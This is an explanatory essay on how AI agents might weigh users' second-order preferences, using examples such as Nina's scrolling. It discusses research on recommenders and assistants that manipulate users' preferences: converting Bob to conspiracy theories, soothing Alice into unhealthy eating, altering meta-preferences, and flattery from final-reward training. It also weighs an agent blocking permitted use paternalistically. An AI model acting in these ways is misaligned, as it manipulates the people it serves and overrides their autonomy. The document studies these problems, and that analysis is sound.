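If p is the probability that she wishes she didn't want to scroll, the expected harm is 4p for opening the feed at once, 1 + p for the delay, and 10 × (1 − p) for the block. The agent should open the feed at once if p is below 33%, use the delay if p is between 33% and 82%, and block the feed only if p is above 82%. At 75%, the three expected harms are 3, 1.75 and 2.5.

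The numbers in the bottom row are based on the assumption that going against Nina's second-order preference harms her. Someone who thinks only what she wants now matters would put a 0 under "Open at once" and a large number under "Block".

### The case for the endorsed want

An agent that acts on second-order preferences applies each user's own standard, whereas a designer who disapproves of phones could block the feed for everybody. The agent would help Nina cut down because she wishes she didn't want to scroll so much, but it would not interfere with her neighbour, who scrolls just as much and is happy about it. An agent that counts only present wants can't treat the two differently.

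*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) describes how a recommender that maximises engagement can trap people in compulsive scrolling that wears away their deeper goals. The recommender measures the user's desire for connection as engagement, the company measures it as daily users, and the market measures it as quarterly revenue.

Second-order preferences may also be steadier. Ashton and Franklin point out that a fast-food restaurant can change what someone wants to eat right now without changing their wish to be healthy, though a chronic illness might change that wish too. An agent that helps someone over months needs a goal that lasts longer than a craving. But stability is only a practical advantage, because people can hold foolish or cruel preferences for decades.

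The strength of each preference also matters. Franklin and colleagues say that a weak second-order preference shouldn't automatically override a strong first-order one. If Nina mildly wishes she scrolled less, but funny videos are helping her through a miserable month, the agent should probably open the feed.

### Watson's question

The philosopher Gary Watson raised the best-known objection in *Free Agency* (1975), a reply to Frankfurt. Nina's wish not to want the feed is itself a want, and Watson argued that it only adds another competing want to the conflict. He asked why a want should have more authority because it is about another want. If its authority comes from a third-order want that approves of it, that want needs approval too, and so on without end. If the series stops at the second level, the stopping point seems arbitrary.

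Frankfurt thought that wholeheartedness ends the series. *Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1987) compares this to checking a sum. Someone who has added up a column of figures could keep checking the answer forever, but she can reasonably stop once she is confident that further checks would give the same result. A person who is wholehearted about a desire can stop for the same reason.

Frankfurt's answer deals with the regress better than with authority. Someone can be completely confident in a wrong sum, and a cult member may be more wholehearted than anyone else. If Nina is wholehearted, the agent learns that it can stop asking her, but not that she is right. And many people who wish they scrolled less are ambivalent about it, so the answer doesn't cover them.

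Watson himself held that authority comes from what people value. When people deliberate, they mostly ask what is worth doing, and seldom which desires they would like to have. Nina may wish to lose her craving for the feed because she thinks an evening with a novel is better. An agent that accepted this view would try to find out what she thinks is worth doing. Watson later conceded that people sometimes wholeheartedly do things they don't think best. Nina might think novels are better than videos and still scroll without guilt.

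Another approach is to ask what a person would want if she were calm, well informed and under no pressure. Franklin and colleagues reply that these conditions are themselves meta-preferences, and that not everyone shares them. Some people feel that their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives.

An agent can often help without settling which of a person's desires has authority. If Nina asked it on Sunday to keep her off the feed, it has an instruction as well as evidence of a desire, and people don't have to settle that question to give instructions about their own affairs. If she only complained about her habit, the agent has no such instruction.

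### Second-order preferences that are bad or borrowed

In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery. Huck has grown up among slaveholders and believes he is stealing from Jim's owner. He decides to turn Jim in, can't bring himself to do it, and concludes he is weak and wicked. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett discussed the case in 1974 as a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality. Huck regards his sympathy as a failing, so an agent that acted on the preference he endorsed would have helped him betray Jim.

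The harm to Jim gives the agent a good reason to refuse, so it doesn't need to claim that Huck endorses his sympathy deep down. People make such claims when they read their own values into someone else's true self, and in Huck's case the claim may well be false. An agent can have limits on harming others that apply whatever its user wants or wants to want.

Cases in which only the user would suffer are harder. Someone with an eating disorder may wish she never felt hungry. A gay man may wish he weren't attracted to men because his church taught him to be ashamed. The agent could discount second-order preferences that other people have imposed, but everyone learns their standards from somewhere, and Nina may have got hers from newspaper articles about screen time.

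It may help to consider whether the person understands where the preference came from. Franklin and colleagues describe an argument that hidden influence violates people's autonomy because they can't correctly understand where the resulting preferences came from. If the man stops wishing he were different once he sees where the wish came from, the agent has grounds to give it little weight. But he may know exactly who taught him to be ashamed and still agree with them. If the agent then refuses to help him change, it is acting on a judgement about his welfare, and its designers should say so instead of presenting the refusal as what he really wants.

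### Paternalism

If the agent blocks the feed for Nina's own good, it treats her much as a strict parent would. A defender can reply that the goal is her own. Franklin and colleagues mention libertarian paternalism, whose supporters accept influence that guides people towards their own goals without coercion or material incentives. A one-minute delay probably meets that standard, but a block doesn't unless she asked for it.

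Even an explicit request can conflict with a later one. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. She later tells it to disregard that and help her order fast food. The assistant can't tell from this request alone whether she is giving in to temptation or has recovered and changed her mind.

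The agent could plan for this by agreeing with Alice, when she sets the rule, on how it can end. For example, a cancellation might take effect only the next morning. If she has really changed her mind, she will still want to cancel then, whereas a craving will probably have passed. The rule could also lapse after a month unless she renews it, so that she isn't bound for years by something she said on one bad day.

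An agent that has only inferred what someone wants to want has a weaker case for overruling her, because it may be wrong and she never agreed to be overruled. It can still mention what it has noticed and offer to help.

### When the agent changes what it is measuring

So far, Nina's preferences have stayed the same while the agent decided what to do about them. But a system that chooses what she sees will also affect what she likes. Ashton and Franklin explain that a recommender that aims for engagement has an incentive to change its users by making them more predictable. If Nina watches more cookery videos each month, it is hard to tell whether the system has discovered her taste, her taste has changed on its own, or the system has changed it.

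Researchers had already proposed ways to remove the incentive. In one, the system chooses content to suit the preferences the user would have had if she had never used it. In another, the system is penalized for changing her preferences in ways that random recommendations wouldn't have. Ashton and Franklin object that neither method takes into account whether she welcomes the change. Someone may be delighted that a music service turned her into a jazz fan. They argue that a system can tell welcome changes from unwelcome ones only by learning what people want to want.

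They therefore propose that recommenders ask for consent. Before showing something likely to change a user's tastes, the system would warn her, as film classifications do, and ask if she minds. Nina might see a note that people who follow a certain channel usually end up watching for an extra hour a night. The system could also show her the preferences it has inferred. If it has inferred that she loves 1970s musicals and she says she doesn't, it can treat the evening she watched three of them as an anomaly.

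Consent of this kind requires the system to predict how a video will change a particular person, which is much harder than predicting whether she will watch it. Ashton and Franklin also admit that a recommender could manipulate users while obeying their meta-preferences, if it changed those meta-preferences first. It could show Nina videos about how silly it is to feel guilty over screen time until she no longer wished to stop. More scrolling would then satisfy both her first-order and second-order preferences. They leave open how easy this would be.

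Carroll and colleagues describe the same thing happening to Alice without anyone intending it. If engineers train her assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, it may learn that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. She ends up eating badly, feeling fine about it, and sincerely approving of what the assistant did, although this outcome would have horrified her when she first asked for help.

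### Which version of a person to please

Carroll and colleagues analyse this problem mathematically. The usual model of an agent that acts step by step has one fixed reward function, which scores each step. They replace it with a family of reward functions:

R_θ(s, a, s′)

Here s is the situation, a is the agent's action, s′ is the situation that follows, and θ is the person's state of mind, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Because the agent's actions can change θ, someone has to decide which θ to use when scoring each step.

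In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He would now score each showing at −100, but would score it at +100 if he became a conspiracy theorist. Doing nothing scores 0, and Bob scores each step by his preferences at the time. The first showing scores −100 and converts him, the second brings the total back to 0, and the third raises it to +100. Any system that plans at least three steps ahead will therefore convert him. Carroll and colleagues prove more generally that if a permanent change in someone's preferences leads to higher average scores than the agent could otherwise achieve, an agent that plans far enough ahead will cause the change.

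We can't tell from the numbers alone that this is wrong. Suppose Bob is a child who hates his first piano lesson and loves every later one. The scores could be identical, but most people would approve of the lessons.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose preferences count.

| Rule | Whose preferences count | How it can fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real-time reward | Hers at each moment | The agent gains by making her easier to please |
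| Final reward | Hers at the end | The agent may change her in any way that wins her approval |
| Initial reward | Hers at the start | It can hold her to preferences she would have outgrown |
| Natural shifts | Those she would have developed without the agent | The agent can't help her improve on them, and may still influence her badly |
| Constrained real-time reward | Hers at each moment, provided the agent doesn't alter how they develop | The agent may have to do almost nothing |
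| Myopic reward | Hers now, looking one step ahead | The agent plans badly and may still choose clickbait |
| Privileged reward | Those that somebody has judged correct | Somebody has to make that judgement |
| Unambiguous improvement | Those of every version of her that could come about | A single objecting version can rule out everything except inaction |

Some current systems work in ways that resemble these rules. A recommender that counts clicks as they happen is close to using real-time reward. Developers often train language models on people's ratings of finished answers, which is closer to using final reward. Carroll and colleagues think this may help explain why such models flatter people.

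An agent that holds to a person's initial preferences gains nothing from changing them for their own sake, but it may keep acting on them after the person's preferences have changed. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. An agent that serves this ambition will push him into poetry. Once he is a poet he dislikes the life, scoring it at −10 per step, yet the agent keeps encouraging him because the original Derek would have wanted it to. *Full-Stack Alignment* raises the opposite worry, that an assistant may reinforce momentary impulses even when the user would later reject them. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the study of changing values from one user to whole populations, and examines how the strength of alignment interacts with changing conditions and with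 who influences whom.

Engineers also can't avoid the problem just by making the agent plan less far ahead. That rules out slow campaigns of persuasion, but clickbait gets clicks immediately, and only an agent that plans further ahead will take into account the trust that clickbait loses.

Carroll and colleagues devised the last rule in the table. The agent may act only if every version of the person would like the results at least as much as if it had done nothing. Among the plans that pass, it picks one that can't be improved for any version without making things worse for another. For Nina, helping her find her sister's video would probably pass. Blocking the feed would fail because the version of her who is happy to scroll would object, and feeding her craving would fail too. In Bob's case, the only plan that passes is to do nothing.

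Carroll and colleagues' model has no direct way to express a second-order preference, because each reward function scores situations and actions but not a change from one reward function to another. They suggest adding scores for such changes. Nina could then give a good score to a week in which her liking for the feed faded, whatever she watched. The agent would still have to decide which of Nina's scores to use, because if she had come to love the feed, she might score the same change badly.

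### Approval after the fact

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran set constraints on how an agent may change someone's preferences while it tries to improve her well-being. One is reflective endorsement:

D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

Here τ is everything that happens over some period, θ_T is the person's state of mind at the end of it, and D is how dissatisfied she is when she looks back. D is high if she would rather have had a different course of events that was readily available. The agent may follow a plan only if D stays within the tolerance ε. Suppose Nina looks back in December on the autumn she spent scrolling, and D is 3 because she would much rather have read novels. If ε is 2, the agent should have acted differently.

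But this constraint has the same weakness as final reward. If the agent has persuaded Nina by December that novels are a waste of time, D is 0 and the agent passes. Kanwal and Tran's separate constraint, bounded influence, helps with this. It limits the gap between her preferences and those she would have developed under some baseline, such as minimal intervention, both at any one time and in total. Suppose her liking for the feed would have stayed at 5 out of 10, but the agent raises it to 6, 7, 8 and 9 over four months. The gaps of 1, 2, 3 and 4 add up to 10, so a total limit of 8 would forbid this even if she ended up delighted.

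The same limit would forbid an agent from lowering her liking to 4, 3, 2 and 1, even if she had asked it to. Ashton and Franklin object to the earlier fixes for this reason. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that no intervention is an inadequate baseline for cases such as addiction, where a person's existing preferences may already be harming her. The baseline can also depend on the setting, and they suggest that an educational system might be compared with a human tutor.

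Their other constraints require the agent to avoid worsening conflict between someone's short-term wants and longer-term commitments, avoid making her factual beliefs less accurate, and preserve her future options when it is unsure what she wants. The last constraint supports giving Nina a delay instead of a block. Kanwal and Tran call all five constraints meta-preferences, but they chose the constraints themselves and say other choices are possible. A user may not share these meta-preferences. For example, someone who enjoys being torn between ambition and idleness may not want a more coherent set of desires. Kanwal and Tran also leave open how to measure dissatisfaction and where to set the limits, so the constraints are a framework for future systems, and engineers can't implement them yet.

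### Norms and values in place of preferences

Some researchers think that ranking preferences is the wrong approach. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that preferences come from people's values and reasons, change with context, and may adapt to oppressive or addictive surroundings. Two of those colleagues, Ashton and Franklin, had argued two years earlier that recommender systems should learn meta-preferences.

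They accept that an agent can sometimes act on what a person would want if she knew more, rather than on what she wants now. If Nina scrolls at night because she wrongly believes it helps her sleep, the agent can tell her that it doesn't. But this doesn't help when someone's values change and neither the old nor the new ones are better informed. Averaging a person's preferences over time would require somebody to decide how much her past, present and future selves should each count.

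Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose instead that an assistant should meet standards for good assistants, which society would have to agree on. They suggest that a good assistant admits that it may not know what someone wants, and doesn't pretend to know which option is best when a choice is hard. It recognises that a person's values can take priority over her immediate requests, and lets those values change without manipulating them. It also refuses to help her harm others. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that developers already do something like this, since the people who rate language models' answers usually judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, not what they would want for themselves.

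These standards deal well with Huck's case, because a good assistant wouldn't help him betray Jim no matter what he endorsed. They are less decisive about Nina, because respect for her autonomy favours opening the feed, while respect for her values favours reminding her of what she said on Sunday. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that an assistant would still have to learn each user's preferences, so their proposal changes how the agent uses what it infers.

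Edelman and colleagues object to meta-preferences more directly, arguing that repairing preferences, whether by correcting for biases or by adding preferences about preferences, requires judgements that the preferences can't supply, such as which conditions distort a choice. They propose "thick models of value", which record why something matters to a person and how it relates to other things she cares about. Nina's entry might record that she values feeling close to her friends. The agent could then see that her friends' messages serve that value and an endless supply of strangers' videos doesn't.

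One method asks people what they pay attention to when they make a meaningful choice. In interviews about how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion, people who first wanted it to quote the Bible often turned out to care about whether she could talk to mentors with more life experience. Participants then judged which values it would be wiser to follow in that situation. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% thought the process and its result were fair, even if their own value didn't win. This is encouraging evidence about agreement on a contested question, but it didn't test whether an agent can help one person with conflicting wants.

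Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as still mostly theoretical. Such models also depend on outside judgements, because somebody has to decide what counts as a value. Edelman and colleagues want to separate values from tastes, passing fads and addictions, and say they restrict only the form of a value, not its content. But someone who is content to scroll through videos may simply like them. If an agent gives her preference little weight because it is only a taste, she may find the agent as overbearing as one that assumes she secretly wants to stop.

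### What developers ask of their assistants

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. Claude should attend to a user's immediate desires, the deeper goals behind her request, and the standards she expects an answer to meet but doesn't state. It should respect her right to make decisions about her own life, and give weight to her long-term flourishing "without being paternalistic". It should also consider whether she would endorse relying on it if she reflected, which is close to asking about a second-order preference.

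The constitution doesn't rank these considerations in a fixed order. When Nina asks for the feed, her immediate desire and her autonomy are reasons to open it, and her long-term flourishing may be a reason to remind her of Sunday's conversation. In a simpler case, if a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude thinks unwise, Claude may voice its concerns but should do as the user asks. By analogy, it might mention Sunday's conversation to Nina once and then open the feed. Anthropic generally prefers such judgement to strict rules because rules can't cover every situation, though it accepts that judgement is less predictable and harder to evaluate.

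In the 2025 versions of its published rules, the Model Spec, OpenAI told its models not to flatter users or steer them to serve the models' own agenda. That should rule out soothing Alice's worries to make her easier to satisfy, but it doesn't settle which of her two requests an assistant should follow. Edelman and colleagues criticise the approach of writing values down as plain text. An instruction to be helpful doesn't specify what to do when a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, so a model may interpret it differently each time.

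Written rules also don't guarantee that an assistant will follow them. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that training is difficult and that Claude may not always live up to the constitution, and Anthropic says it will be open about such departures, for example in its published model reports. To measure how well an assistant handles second-order preferences, a tester would need users who make the same request but differ in what they want to want. Nina and her contented neighbour could both ask for the feed at eleven at night. An assistant that opens it for both without comment ignores Nina's wish, and one that lectures both applies its own opinion. The tester should also include a user with an unfashionable second-order preference, such as one who enjoys the feed and wishes she felt less guilty about it.
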